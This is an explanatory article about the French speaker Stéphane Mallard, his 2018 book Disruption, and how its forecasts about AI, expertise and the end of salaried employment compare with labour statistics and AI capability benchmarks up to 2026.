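# Stéphane Mallard: career, the book Disruption, and its forecasts about AI and work

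## Studies, early jobs and the career as a speaker

Stéphane Mallard is a French conference speaker and entrepreneur who wrote the 2018 book *Disruption*. Its subtitle translates as "Artificial intelligence, end of salaried employment, augmented humanity". Salaried employment (*salariat* in French) is work under a contract in which the worker accepts an employer's direction in return for a wage and legal protection. Mallard expects it to die out. He uses "disruption" to mean any technological change that makes an established firm, job or habit obsolete. Business schools, following the Harvard professor Clayton Christensen, use the word more narrowly for a cheap and at first inferior product that improves until it displaces the market leaders.

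The book drew some notice in France. Dunod reports on its catalogue page, *Disruption*, that the jury for the 2019 prize of the Académie des Sciences Commerciales gave the book a mention, though not the prize. The publisher also quotes a regional newspaper, *Le Dauphiné libéré*, and a talk show on the television channel C8. The academic Vincent Mariscal also took up the book, citing Mallard at the start of *« Libération » et « fin » du salariat*, a paper on whether the end of salaried employment is a reality or a fiction of management writing.

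Mariscal, who works at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium, introduces Mallard simply as an essayist. The main sources for Mallard's life are Dunod and A-Speakers, an agency that markets speakers to companies and event organisers, and both have a commercial interest in promoting him.

### Studies and first jobs

According to the A-Speakers profile *Stéphane Mallard*, Mallard was born in France, made many long trips to the United States as a child and learned to code at 12. He took a degree in economics at the Université du Québec à Montréal, a public French-speaking university in Canada, and then a master's at Sciences Po Paris, a selective university best known for politics and the social sciences. Dunod's author page, also titled *Stéphane Mallard*, lists the same two institutions. Neither source gives the dates of the degrees or the subject of the master's.

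A-Speakers presents Mallard as an expert in technology, innovation and artificial intelligence, but the only technical training it mentions is the coding he learned as a boy. That need not count against a book on the future of employment, a subject on which an economist's views are worth at least as much as an engineer's, but it matters more for his predictions of what machines will be able to do. Unless his jobs in technology were more technical than their description suggests, he made those predictions as an observer who had not built such systems himself.

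Dunod and A-Speakers describe Mallard's early jobs differently. Dunod says he held "plusieurs postes dans le numérique" (several posts in digital). A-Speakers says he held several positions on digital transformation, the reorganising of a company's work around software and data, "in consulting, financial and tech firms". Both can be true, since the French phrase could cover a job at a software company or a digital job at an insurer. The bureau's version is more specific and more useful for selling talks, because a bank or consultancy may prefer a speaker who has worked in its own kind of business. Neither company gives an employer, job title or year, so an outsider cannot check either description.

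Any claim that Mallard moved into AI from finance therefore relies on a single word, "financial", which could refer to a bank, an insurer, an asset manager or a payments company. The bureau describes his work as digital transformation, which is a different job from trading or investing. He may have worked in a bank, but neither company says so.

A third account offers little independent confirmation. DN Africa's *Stéphane Mallard announced the opportunities offered by the digital revolution* (2023), a promotional article on a fashion site, says he worked in "consulting firms, financial companies, and technology companies". It follows the bureau's biography almost point by point, from the early programming to the two universities, and its description of the book is nearly a direct translation of Dunod's blurb. It adds no detail about the jobs.

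Even the accounts from the publisher, Dunod, and the bureau, A-Speakers, are probably not independent of each other. Dunod says Mallard speaks to companies, *grandes écoles* (France's selective higher-education schools) and the general public to raise awareness of what is at stake in digital technology. A-Speakers says he speaks "in corporations, schools and for the general public, to raise awareness" of the digital revolution's impact. Both list the same audiences in the same order and give the same purpose. The bureau's English also reads like a translation. Its phrase "occupied several positions" is odd in English but matches Dunod's "occupé plusieurs postes", which is normal French.

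The simplest explanation is that both companies used the same biographical note, supplied by Mallard or someone acting for him. Publishers and bureaus routinely ask people for their own biographies, so this isn't improper, but it means the companies' agreement adds little to Mallard's own word. The claims about his degrees are safer because the institutions are named and could contradict a false claim, whereas the line about past employers is too vague for anyone to contradict.

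### Casual Shake and the talks

In 2018, the year Disruption was published, Mallard founded Casual Shake. It is unclear what the firm does. A-Speakers mentions its launch and Mallard's many talks in the same sentence, without explaining how the two are connected. DN Africa does connect them, writing that he launched Casual Shake "offering conferences" in Europe and the United States, but it may simply be rewording the sentence from A-Speakers. Dunod calls him an entrepreneur but doesn't mention the company.

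None of the three describes a product, a client or an employee. Casual Shake is most likely the business through which Mallard sells his talks, a common arrangement among professional speakers. If so, "entrepreneur" here means that he works for himself, roughly as he expects most other people to do eventually.

A-Speakers offers Mallard as a speaker on six subjects: artificial intelligence, the digital revolution, the disruption of marketing, start-up culture, human resources and skills, and life with algorithms. The talk on human resources is the closest to the book's argument about expertise. Its forecast is that professionals will pass on what they know by training algorithms, expertise will then become a commodity available anywhere at much the same price, and people will have to become better at empathy. Personnel departments are supposed to bring about this change. A related point in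 the talk on artificial intelligence is that AI not only automates or speeds up existing work but also changes which activities in a business are worth paying for, and so which skills a company needs.

The marketing talk has the most distinctive idea, which is that companies will use AI to learn more about their customers and reach them in new ways, but customers will have their own AI to protect them from this. Marketing could then lose much of its effect unless companies change their approach. This prediction is easier to test than the bureau's promise that every industry faces "tremendous" change.

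Two of the other subjects are closer to management advice. According to the bureau's summary, large companies still run on habits suited to the twentieth century: vertical hierarchies, command-and-control management, outdated performance indicators and a culture of secrecy. They should open up, model themselves on start-ups, and give people fast, direct service. The talk on algorithms is about how software will make more and more decisions on people's behalf, and it ends with the question of how predictable people are.

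Much of this matches the chapter list that Dunod prints for the book, which has empathy sweeping away expertise and a company culture that is killing its owner. One chapter has no counterpart among the six talks, and it is the one on the "inevitable death" of salaried employment. In the bureau's catalogue the idea appears only in the title of the book. Mallard may well raise it on stage. Still, many of the bureau's likely customers are employers, and a talk that asks the human resources department to lead the way assumes that there will be staff for it to manage. (The chapter on meditation, neuroscience and drugs has no talk of its own either.)

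The evidence for Mallard's success as a speaker comes from promotional claims. DN Africa credits him with more than 600 "conferences". The French *conférence* usually means a talk, so this presumably counts talks he has given, not events he has organised. If he gave them all between the start of 2018 and November 2023, he averaged about two a week for nearly six years, including long stretches when the pandemic closed most conference halls. A full-time speaker who also worked online could manage that. The article gives no starting date or list of talks, so the count may also include some from before 2018.

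A-Speakers calls Mallard a best-selling author in France but gives no sales figure. His publisher, Dunod, would know the sales, yet it doesn't make this claim on its page for the book, where it would help sell copies. The page instead cites the jury's mention and press quotations. That doesn't show that the book sold badly, but the only sources for "best-selling" are the bureau and event publicity.

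### Optimism, and the record since 2023

Mallard's public manner is cheerful. The speakers' bureau A-Speakers says he believes that technology creates "a brighter future for all, with addressable challenges", and describes his talks as inspiring and a little provocative. His publisher, Dunod, quotes a similarly cheerful line from the C8 programme: everyone is affected by this revolution, and that is the good news. Dunod takes a more threatening tone in its own blurb, telling readers that they urgently need to understand the new rules and disrupt themselves "pour ne pas disparaître" (so as not to disappear).

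The warning and the optimism fit together well enough as a sales pitch: change is coming for everybody, it will be good for those who prepare, and the speaker can show them how. The argument is incomplete, because a future that is brighter for all ought to include people who fail to prepare, and A-Speakers does not say what happens to them. The bureau also repeats Mallard's joking boast that hearing him is "like reading 50 books within an hour!" This is a fair description of what he sells, a quick synthesis of a large subject for people who have not followed it.

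The only event these accounts name is No Code Day in Paris, which the software company Creatio organised for business and IT managers. Creatio sells "no-code" tools, which let people build software without writing code, for automating office work and managing customer records. DN Africa lists Mallard as a speaker in an article headed with the date 5 November 2023. That was a Sunday, an unlikely day for a business conference, so it may be the date of the article rather than the event.

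There is no report of what Mallard told the managers. DN Africa promises an "announcement" about the end of the wage earner, then summarises the book. Its summary recommends creativity, adaptability and critical thinking, which would suit almost any book about technology and work, and omits empathy, which is central to Mallard's own chapter list.

Unfortunately, the article includes nothing from him on generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. ChatGPT had come out a year earlier, and because he had forecast the decline of expertise in 2018, an audience of software buyers would have wanted to know what he thought of a program that could draft a contract or write code. His later statements on the subject are hard to find.

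Mallard was still for hire in late March 2026, when A-Speakers' booking page, *Non-binding request for Stéphane Mallard*, was online with the same biography as his full profile. The latest dated event in that biography is the founding of Casual Shake. In the full profile, A-Speakers writes that AI is no longer science fiction and that machines "are now learning", but does not mention chatbots or language models. The bureau may rarely revise its pages, so the profile may not reflect what Mallard now tells audiences.

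His views on AI risk and regulation are just as unclear. None of the six talks is about either. The marketing talk comes closest, since it starts from the power that AI gives companies over their customers, but the protection it proposes is for customers to have AI of their own, and the bureau's summary doesn't mention law. The promotional pages don't show whether Mallard thinks this protection would be enough, or whether he has said so anywhere since 2023.

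## The 2018 book and its argument about expertise and salaried work

Dunod sells *Disruption* as a printed book and an ebook. Mariscal cites a 2018 edition, while Dunod's author page gives July 2019, probably the date of a reprint or a second edition. To show the book's reception, Dunod advertises only the prize jury's mention and the two press quotations, with no review from a national newspaper or an academic journal.

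The book has three parts. The first covers technology, moving from ubiquitous devices to thought-controlled machines and then to artificial intelligence and "intelligent assistants", Mallard's term for software that knows its user's needs and deals with companies on the user's behalf. The second part is about the landmarks (*repères*) that guide people at work. It opens with the death of salaried employment and continues with four "demands" of disruption, a chapter calling the digital world Darwinian, a chapter in which empathy and attention sweep away knowledge and expertise, and one on exponential acceleration. In the third part, Mallard advises readers to reverse their beliefs about human resources, think like entrepreneurs and kill their company's culture. He predicts the death of salaried employment three chapters before he makes his main case about expertise, although the prediction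 depends heavily on that case.

The page numbers for each step of the argument come from Mariscal's paper. Mariscal quotes the book to criticise it, and his references stop at page 101, so Mallard may have hedged some of these claims in sentences that Mariscal had no reason to quote.

### From the assistant to the platform

Mallard starts with the customer. He expects voice assistants, which in 2018 mostly answered simple requests, to anticipate what people want and reply creatively (pp. 4 and 32). He predicts that a company will then have to win over the assistant before it can reach the person. If the company disappoints, the assistant will end the relationship, and companies that lose it will disappear "purement et simplement" (p. 87).

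Mallard thinks AI will also affect the professions, including lawyers, doctors, university professors and even company heads (p. 84). He was not alone in thinking that automation might affect experts early. In *Le futur du travail en présence de formes artificielles d'intelligence* (2020), Yves Caseau argued that automation can often start more easily with experts' jobs than with generalists'. He quoted *The Second Machine Age*, by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, in which the jobs of stock analysts and petrochemical engineers are in danger while those of gardeners and cooks are safe for decades. Mallard goes further, as he thinks everything can and should be disrupted (p. 2).

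Expertise then becomes a commodity, as Mallard also argues in the talk on skills offered through A-Speakers. If legal knowledge sells at the same market price whoever supplies it, a lawyer can't earn more by knowing more law. To earn more, she has to offer something the software lacks, which Mallard takes to be empathy.

Mallard next predicts that algorithms will make each worker's performance "directement mesurables et quantifiables" (directly measurable and quantifiable, p. 6). He expects people to live from tasks that they find through a platform, which will pay them for each one (p. 92), and to need a good reputation to get the next. He calls this *micro-intérim digital*, or digital micro-temping (p. 101). He presents it as the cure for a flaw in employment, which is that employees can be tempted to put their own comfort before the company's success. Someone who lives from task to task,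 he argues, has the same interests as the company (p. 97). In his view, employees accept a lower standard of living than an entrepreneur's in exchange for security (pp. 91 and 94).

Mallard predicts that the least competent workers will be the ones looking for an employment contract, and that "être salarié sera synonyme d'incompétence" (being an employee will be synonymous with incompetence, pp. 94–95).

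Suppose a kitchen manufacturer employs a lawyer who spends much of her week checking suppliers' contracts. In the future Mallard predicts, the company's software compares a new contract with thousands of others and flags a clause that would leave the company liable for unlimited damages. The supplier is an old partner and sensitive about changes, so a person has to call him. The company posts the call as a two-hour task on a platform, which offers it to lawyers with high ratings for difficult conversations. One of them persuades the supplier to accept a cap on damages, then is paid and gets a new rating. The manufacturer no longer needs a lawyer on the payroll. If its former lawyer looks for another permanent job, employers will suspect that her ratings don't bring her enough work to live on.

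### Replacing experts does not make them independent

The example moves from a claim about technology, that software can do most of an expert's work, to a claim about working arrangements, that the expert will do the rest as a freelancer. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. The manufacturer could keep its lawyer, give her the software and have her handle five times as many contracts, along with the calls to touchy suppliers. It could also dismiss her and let the purchasing manager make the calls. If the software becomes good enough to negotiate too, there may be no two-hour task left for anyone, employed or independent.

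Mallard's list of professions is also a poor match for the conclusion. Many French lawyers and doctors already work for themselves, university professors are mostly civil servants, and company heads often have no employment contract. AI could transform all of these occupations without ending much ordinary salaried employment.

The assistants don't close the gap either. They change how a company sells, and a company under pressure from its customers' software might want freelancers, whom it can drop when orders fall. It might equally want its own trained staff, because Mallard says on page 87 that the company must maintain a strong bond of trust with the assistant, and a stream of strangers could easily damage that.

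The line about incompetence has a better argument behind it, which economists call adverse selection. Suppose three lawyers do work worth €40, €60 and €80 an hour, and their employer can't tell them apart, so it pays each the average, €60. The best lawyer leaves for a platform where her ratings earn her €80. The remaining lawyers' work is worth €50 on average, so the employer cuts the wage to €50, and the second lawyer leaves too. Only the weakest lawyer stays, and from then on a permanent job is a bad sign about a lawyer's ability.

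But this works only if the employer can't measure each lawyer's work, and Mallard expects algorithms to measure it. An employer with the same algorithms could pay the best lawyer €80 and keep her. She might also accept less than €80 in exchange for a steady income, sick pay and an easier time getting a mortgage. Mallard himself says that employees buy security. Buying insurance isn't seen as a sign of incompetence, since people of every level of ability do it.

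Platform work in France did not appear to attract the most able workers, either. According to 2023 slides from IRES, a research institute that works for the French trade unions, 42% of couriers who had been on platforms for less than six months had no schooling beyond *collège*, which normally ends at about age 15. At the delivery company Stuart, 64% of couriers were students. Couriers do different work from lawyers, so these figures are weak evidence about the professions, but they are evidence about the model that Mallard chose as his example. IRES also warned that platform reputation blurs the line between competence and professional qualification. For example, a client may give a lawyer five stars for being pleasant on the phone, but may not learn for years whether the clause she drafted was sound.

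Micro-temping also poses a problem for empathy, the one skill Mallard expects to gain value. If expertise has become a commodity, ratings will mostly have to reflect how well people deal with other people. Much of that depends on knowing them. A lawyer who has handled a supplier for ten years knows when to call him and what not to mention. Micro-temping breaks up the long relationships in which people build that knowledge, and it has algorithms score their empathy after each task.

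### Coase and the price of using a market

Whether companies will buy work task by task is an old question in economics. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase asked why companies exist if markets are so good at directing resources. *The Economist*, in *Coase's theory of the firm* (2017), gives his example of an employee who moves to another division because a manager orders it, rather than for higher pay. Coase answered that using a market costs money. Eli Dourado, in a commentary also called *The Nature of the Firm*, lists among these "transaction costs" the cost of finding out the relevant prices and of negotiating contracts that cover every contingency and leave no room for opportunism. An employment contract avoids much of this cost because the worker agrees once, within limits, to follow the employer's directions, instead of bargaining over every job.

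Directing people also costs money, because managers make mistakes and staff are sometimes idle. A company therefore does a task itself as long as organising it inside costs less than buying it outside. Coase knew that this could favour very small units. He gave an example similar to micro-temping from the Lancashire cotton industry, where a weaver could rent power and a place to work and get looms and yarn on credit.

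For Mallard's forecast to come true, AI has to lower the cost of using the market by more than it lowers the cost of organising work inside the company. Suppose a manufacturer needs a contract checked, which takes €100 of a lawyer's time whether she is an employee or an outsider. Finding and briefing an outsider adds €40, and supervising an employee adds €30, so the manufacturer employs her. If AI reduces the €40 to €10 but the €30 only to €20, the outsider becomes cheaper, at €110 against €120. If it reduces them to €20 and €10, the employee remains cheaper, at €110 against €120. Coase made the same point about the telephone, which could make companies larger or smaller depending on which of the two costs it lowered more.

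Mallard has good reasons to expect work to move to the market. Software can search thousands of lawyers in a second, compare their records and draft the terms. In *Vers la fin du salariat ?*, a paper in the Annales des Mines of November 2017, a group of engineers from the Corps des mines, an elite French state service, observed that digital tools help companies contract work out by lowering transaction costs. They wrote that, at the extreme, a company no longer organises work and only divides it into tasks and matches supply with demand. Mallard described something very similar a year later.

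But AI also lowers the cost of management. It can brief new staff, track projects and answer questions that used to go to a supervisor. It does this best with access to a company's own files, which the company may not want to show to each new freelancer. In *Beaucoup de salariés vont devenir des managers d'agents IA* (2026), Augustin Landier and David Thesmar expect many employees to become managers of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Companies would then buy fewer tasks from outsiders because their own staff could hand them to software. Coase's theory doesn't settle which effect is stronger, and Mallard doesn't compare them, as far as Mariscal reports the book.

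It is also doubtful that a platform such as Uber is a market in Coase's sense. *Travailleurs de plateforme* (2023), a presentation by the Conseil national des barreaux, the national body for French lawyers, quotes an advocate general of the EU's Court of Justice who considered Uber a real organiser and operator of urban transport rather than a mere intermediary. It also cites a January 2019 ruling in which the Paris court of appeal found that a driver had become part of a transport service that Uber had created. A platform that sets the fare, assigns the trip and removes drivers with poor ratings is directing work, much as a manager does. Workers may therefore lose the employment contract but still be managed.

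### Mariscal's critique

Mariscal objects to this argument. He studied about fifty handbooks of management and communication, published between 1981 and 2011, and added *Disruption* to update his analysis. He uses the term neomanagement for this literature, which since the 1980s has encouraged workers to be autonomous, flexible and fond of change. Neomanagement writers present each new technology as inevitable and treat people who resist as conservatives or technophobes. They reject Taylorism, the system in which managers plan the work and workers carry out small prescribed steps, and want employees to behave like entrepreneurs inside the company.

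Mariscal therefore regards Mallard's idea as a more explicit version of an old one, which he traces to these handbooks and to libertarians and anarcho-capitalists since the late 1970s. The resemblance is convincing, especially in the contrast between the timid employee and the bold entrepreneur. But it is weak evidence against the forecast, since people can predict something too early for decades and then be right. Mariscal also notes a large difference, which is that Mallard wants to do without the employment contract altogether. The handbook writers wanted to "liberate" salaried employment, with less outside regulation and more self-control, but they kept the employee's subordination because production depended on it.

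Mariscal also finds a paradox in the book. Mallard dismisses multinationals, with their bureaucracy and thousands of employees, yet praises Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg, who all built them. Mallard could answer that he admires how these companies began, or that Uber shows how a giant can operate with few employees for its size. The second answer fails for Bezos, because Amazon had more than half a million employees when the book came out, many of them in warehouses where software already measured their work closely. If the most admired disrupters hire on this scale, disruption and salaried employment are more compatible than Mallard allows.

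A third objection concerns language. Mariscal connects the promise of assistants that always communicate fluidly and relevantly with cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of control and communication, and with a mathematical theory that Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver developed for telecommunications. Human conversation is subjective and full of misunderstandings, and he suspects that the dream of removing these is a plan to make human relations more profitable. He grants that an AI may one day understand a person perfectly, but says a person will never understand an AI that way. This worry seems fair when an assistant negotiates for someone who can't follow its reasons, though Mariscal supports it with the history of ideas rather than any study of people using such software.

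Mariscal's most serious charge is that ending salaried employment would replace the employee's subordination with a total one. Workers would be driven by the need to consume, or even by hunger, while shareholders took the profit. Each would compete alone, so collective resistance would weaken. "Total" is a strong word for the subordination of someone who can switch between three platforms, and Mariscal relies on what management writers say, without interviews or earnings data from platform workers. But the danger is real, because a driver with 4,000 good ratings on one platform usually starts from zero on the next, which makes it harder to leave.

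Mariscal concludes that the "liberation" of employees is a fiction, but he concedes that the "end" of salaried employment "semble pouvoir se produire dans un avenir proche" (seems able to happen in the near future). He gives no employment figures to support this. His view is close to Mallard's on whether salaried employment will end, but they disagree about whether that would be good. He later returned to the subject in *L'aiguillon de la fin* (2024), a chapter on a group of books about the future of work. Their authors expect employment to give way to "uberisation" and empathy to become the only valuable human skill, a description that closely fits *Disruption*. In the chapter, Mariscal argues that these authors promise an end to voluntary servitude while drawing attention away from forms of alienation more powerful than employment.

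Mallard's best reply would be to offer workers the protection he promises customers in his marketing talk: an intelligent assistant that compares platforms, refuses bad terms and carries its user's record from one platform to another. He could add that many people want to leave salaried work. The think tank Institut Montaigne, in *Travailleurs des plateformes*, found that platform workers shared a wish to earn money very quickly and free themselves from salaried work.

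This reply answers part of the charge about subordination, but it conflicts with Mallard's claim about expertise. An assistant can find the highest offer for a lawyer's time, but if her knowledge is a commodity, that offer will be low, because thousands of others can do the same task and have equally good assistants. She would have bargaining power only if her empathy were scarce, and Mallard wants everybody to develop empathy.

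### The French debate of 2015 to 2018

The French debate over the end of salaried employment was at least three years old when *Disruption* appeared in 2018. In October 2015, the economists Landier and Thesmar (2015) disputed the forecast in a newspaper article titled *Non, la fin du salariat n'est pas pour demain* ("No, the end of salaried employment is not coming tomorrow"). Two months later, the philosopher Bernard Stiegler told Ariel Kyrou (2015) in an interview for the magazine *Society* that employment was in gradual but unavoidable decline, and that this was perhaps good news.

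The Corps des mines engineers set out to study how salaried employment was dying, but changed their minds. Employees made up 56% of people in work in France in 1900, 65% in 1950, 85% in 1989 and 89.65% at the end of 2015, which was close to the record. The self-employed share had risen slightly, from a low of 8.79% in 2001 to 10.35% in 2015, but the engineers attributed this largely to the growth of services. Within market services, the self-employed share was the same in 2015 as in 1996. Half of those who registered as *micro-entrepreneurs*, a simplified status for the self-employed, did so to earn money on the side, so registering did not always mean leaving a job.

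These figures are evidence against the claim that the end was already under way, which Mallard seems to make by choosing Uber and Airbnb as symbols. They are weaker evidence against a forecast about AI, because hardly any company in 2015 had software that could do a lawyer's work.

Labour sociologists and an economist also debated salaried work in *Le salariat*, which Bouffartigue, Monchatre and colleagues introduced in *La nouvelle revue du travail* in 2018, the year *Disruption* came out. The economist, Christophe Ramaux, defended the protections that come with employment and pointed to how stable it had remained. Three quarters of jobs were still permanent, half of all employees had been with their employer for more than ten years, and insecure employment had fallen along with unemployment between 1998 and 2002. That fall suggests that many people did precarious work because jobs were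 scarce, rather than for the freedom it offered.

Only Mirella Giannini, a sociologist in Naples, argued that salaried work was in decline, by which she meant that people valued it less. She had studied young people in insecure work in southern Italy, for whom a salaried job was no longer central to social life. She accepted that a large majority of workers were still employees. Patrick Cingolani also had some sympathy for those who wanted to leave salaried work, since workers have always resented subordination, but the alternatives that interested him were closer to a weekly "non-market" with free goods in a protest camp than to a platform with ratings. Martine D'Amours thought the main threat was that companies were splitting into networks of contractors, which made it hard to say who was responsible for a worker, employed or not.

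Her point fits a figure in the engineers' paper. Fixed-term or agency jobs of less than three months accounted for almost nine in ten hires in France, up from one in two in 1982. These jobs are the closest match in the French data of the time to the short assignments Mallard describes, but the people in them were all employees.

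## How the book's forecasts stand in December 2026

Three of Mallard's forecasts can now be compared with evidence: that AI will take over expert work, that salaried employment will die out, and that personal assistants will come between companies and their customers. The passages Mariscal quotes give no dates for them, so they are hard to prove wrong. Eight years on, it is fairer to ask whether things have moved the way Mallard predicted, and how fast.

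### AI and expert work

This forecast comes true only if software does most of an expert's work well enough for paying clients to accept it. Because Mallard expects expertise to become a commodity, clients must also stop paying more for experts who know more. The second condition could fail even if software became very capable, for example if the best lawyers still charged double.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests what software can do, using 240 finished projects selected from a collection that came mostly from freelancers on Upwork, a platform where clients hire people for online work. Each project comes with the client's brief, the freelancer's starting files and the finished result. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

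An AI agent gets the brief and the files and has to deliver the finished work. Three people compare this work with the professional's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The agent's score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the professional's.

In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Many of the failures were crude, such as an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. Within eight months the best score had risen to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model, released in November 2026, at 41.3%, more than sixteen times the October 2025 best, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

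Some of the rise comes from more favourable test conditions. In its 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale AI, gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI to criticise its drafts. This is a reasonable way to find out what AI can do, but it makes the early and late scores less comparable. The center also allowed Claude Fable 5 up to $150 per project, not far below the median cost of $200 for a human to do the work.

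The index has little bearing on the lawyers and doctors on Mallard's list. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client or belonging to a team, so it includes nothing like a lawyer's phone call to a touchy supplier. Mallard could reply that such calls take the empathy he expects to survive. But the index also provides little information about liability, and somebody has to answer for a contract clause that fails. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) lists the need for human accountability as one reason an occupation might survive even if AI can do many of its tasks.

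Liability may protect a profession without protecting most of the people who work in it. At a hearing in April 2026, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Effets structurels prévisibles de l’intelligence artificielle sur le marché de l’emploi* (2026), the deputy Olivier Fayssat gave the example of notaries, the legal officers who authenticate French property sales. He said notaries would always be needed to take responsibility for the deeds, but only one clerk in ten would remain. His figure was a guess, though a plausible one. The economist Axelle Arquié told the same hearing that translators, lawyers and consultants risked being reduced to checking what AI produces. Mallard, by contrast, expects experts to spend their time on human contact.

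There is now some evidence on the price of expertise too. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles. They followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. After ChatGPT came out, demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. For that work, a freelancer's profile, education, job history and client ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who would get the job. The hourly rate became more useful for predicting this, and demand moved towards cheaper freelancers.

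This is close to what Mallard predicted, but the effect is small, as the signs of expertise kept more than 90% of their predictive power. The result also fits poorly with his expectation that people will live off their reputation on platforms, because client ratings are among the signals that lost value. If clients increasingly choose on price, a good reputation will earn people less.

Research on customer support also suggests that expertise is becoming less scarce. *L'IA ne va pas supprimer l'emploi* (Gaie and Langlois-Berthelot, 2026) cites research in which an AI assistant made support staff more productive on average and helped the less experienced most. Experience gives workers less of an advantage when beginners gain more than veterans. The paper also warns that if AI does the first draft and the initial research, beginners lose the tasks they used to learn from. A profession could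 then run short of the experts who are supposed to check the AI's work.

Mallard was right about the direction of change. The pace of progress since 2025 makes the rest of his forecast plausible for work that a freelancer can deliver as a file, although the best model still fell short of the professional on 59% of the projects. It is still unclear whether the forecast will hold for law and medicine, because clients in those fields also pay for someone they can trust and can sue if necessary.

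### The end of salaried employment

This forecast would be correct if the share of working people who are employees fell sharply and most of the others worked for themselves. Job losses alone would not be enough, because an employee who loses her job to software does not necessarily become the independent worker Mallard describes.

Insee, France's national statistics institute, published the starting figures in *Emploi, chômage, revenus du travail* (2019) and the latest year-end figures in *Le marché du travail en 2025* (2026). The shares below and the number of self-employed people in 2025 are calculated from its rounded totals.

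| | End of 2018 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People in work | 28.0 million | 30.5 million |
| Employees | 25.2 million | 27.0 million |
| Self-employed | 2.9 million | 3.5 million |
| Employees as a share of people in work | 90% | 88.5% |

The share of employees has fallen by about 1.5 points since the book came out, while their number has grown by 1.8 million. At that rate, employees would become a minority in about 180 years. Even this small fall calls for some caution. Insee's *Statuts d'emploi et sous‑emploi* (2019), which uses a different headcount, puts the self-employed at 11.7% of people in work in 2018, about the same as the 2025 share in the table. Carelessly comparing the two series could therefore hide the whole change.

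Recent figures fit Mallard's forecasts a little better. Insee's *Le marché du travail en 2024* (2025) reports that the self-employed share rose by 0.4 points in 2024. In 2025 self-employment grew again, while the number of private-sector employees fell. The bulletin *Connaissance de l'emploi* describes self-employed people as competing for some of the work that employees used to do. Even so, Insee (2026) reports that private companies had 1.0 million more employees in the second quarter of 2026 than before the pandemic.

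Self-employment can also rise for reasons other than AI or platforms. France Stratégie's *Salarié ou indépendant* (2017) traced an earlier revival to the growth of services, where companies used freelancers for flexibility and to contract work out. Not everyone who registers as a *micro-entrepreneur* gives up a job. In the thirty years before *Disruption*, salaried work had spread among farmers, shopkeepers and the liberal professions, which include many lawyers and doctors, so some of the experts on Mallard's list were becoming employees.

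Short contracts have also become less common, contrary to Mallard's forecast. The share of employment in fixed-term and agency jobs, the closest match for micro-temping, peaked in 2017, the year before the book, and had fallen by 1.5 points by 2024. Insee's *Une photographie du marché du travail en 2025* shows a third consecutive annual fall, to 9.4%. The trend in permanent contracts fits his forecast better, because their share of employment fell by 4.9 points between 2004 and 2022, though it has risen slightly since.

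According to Gaie and Langlois-Berthelot, a study by the credit insurer Coface and the Observatoire des emplois menacés et émergents, a research group that Arquié co-founded, estimates that AI threatens nearly 5 million jobs in France by the end of the decade, or about one in six. At the April hearing, the committee's chair, Frédéric Valletoux, corrected press reports of the estimate. He said the study estimates the percentage of tasks that AI could automate and leaves out the effect on demand. If software makes legal opinions much cheaper, for example, clients may ask for more of them, and the firm may keep its staff.

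Even job losses on that scale would not make Mallard right. If 5 million employees lost their jobs and none found other work, 22 million of the 25.5 million people still working would be employees, or 86%. If the same 5 million all became freelancers, the share would drop to 72%, and only that outcome would look much like the book's forecast.

The economists at the hearing disagreed about how bad the job losses might be. Arquié thought losses were certain, even if new jobs eventually replaced the old ones, and that retraining alone would not be enough. Simon Bunel of the Banque de France said estimates of exposed jobs in rich countries ran from 5% to 60%, and that an exposed job would not necessarily be cut. He had found that companies that adopted older kinds of AI, before 2021, employed fewer people in the jobs the AI targeted but more in others. Laure Baquero, who forecasts for the unemployment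 insurance body Unédic, attributed the range of estimates partly to different assumptions about what AI could do and what society would let it do. They discussed lost jobs, training and sharing the gains, rather than employees turning into freelancers.

In a 2025 written question, *Stratégie nationale face au développement de l'IA*, the deputy René Pilato asked whether the government had a plan for a net loss of more than 10% of salaried jobs in under five years. That threshold, 2.7 million jobs based on the level at the end of 2025, is a useful yardstick. Insee's detailed quarterly estimates now include the self-employed (Insee, 2026), so it should soon be possible to see whether people who lose salaried jobs start working for themselves.

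AI may be hurting freelance work, Mallard's alternative to employment, more than employment itself. The Remote Labor Index consists largely of the kind of short, self-contained projects that he expects people to live from. According to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Upwork acknowledged in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. In the first half of the year, entry-level projects on the platform fell by 29.3% and projects overall by 19.1%. Clients can cause this decline without dismissing anyone, by using a chatbot to do a job instead of posting it.

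Some freelancers are doing well. *Work at the Frontier*, a study by OpenAI with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies benefit from that message, but it fits the idea that clients still need people for bigger and less routine jobs, whereas micro-temping depends on many small ones. Freelancing also doesn't look like a permanent move for the most able workers. Apec, which helps French managers and professionals find work, describes freelancers in this group as living between freedom and insecurity, and treats a return to salaried work as an option when the constraints become too heavy.

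European law is now moving in the opposite direction from the book. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write Directive 2024/2831 on platform work into national law. Under the directive, if the facts show that a platform directs and controls a worker, the worker is presumed to be an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. What counts as direction and control depends on national law and practice, read together with the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. The directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend a worker or close an account.

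The directive's presumption of employment matters especially in France, where the labour code has long presumed that people registered as self-employed are not employees. A freelancer who sets her own prices and chooses her own clients should still be able to stay independent. But Mallard expects algorithms to measure each worker's performance, and if a platform used those measurements to assign work and punish refusals, a court would have good evidence that it controlled its workers, making it harder for the platform to avoid employing them.

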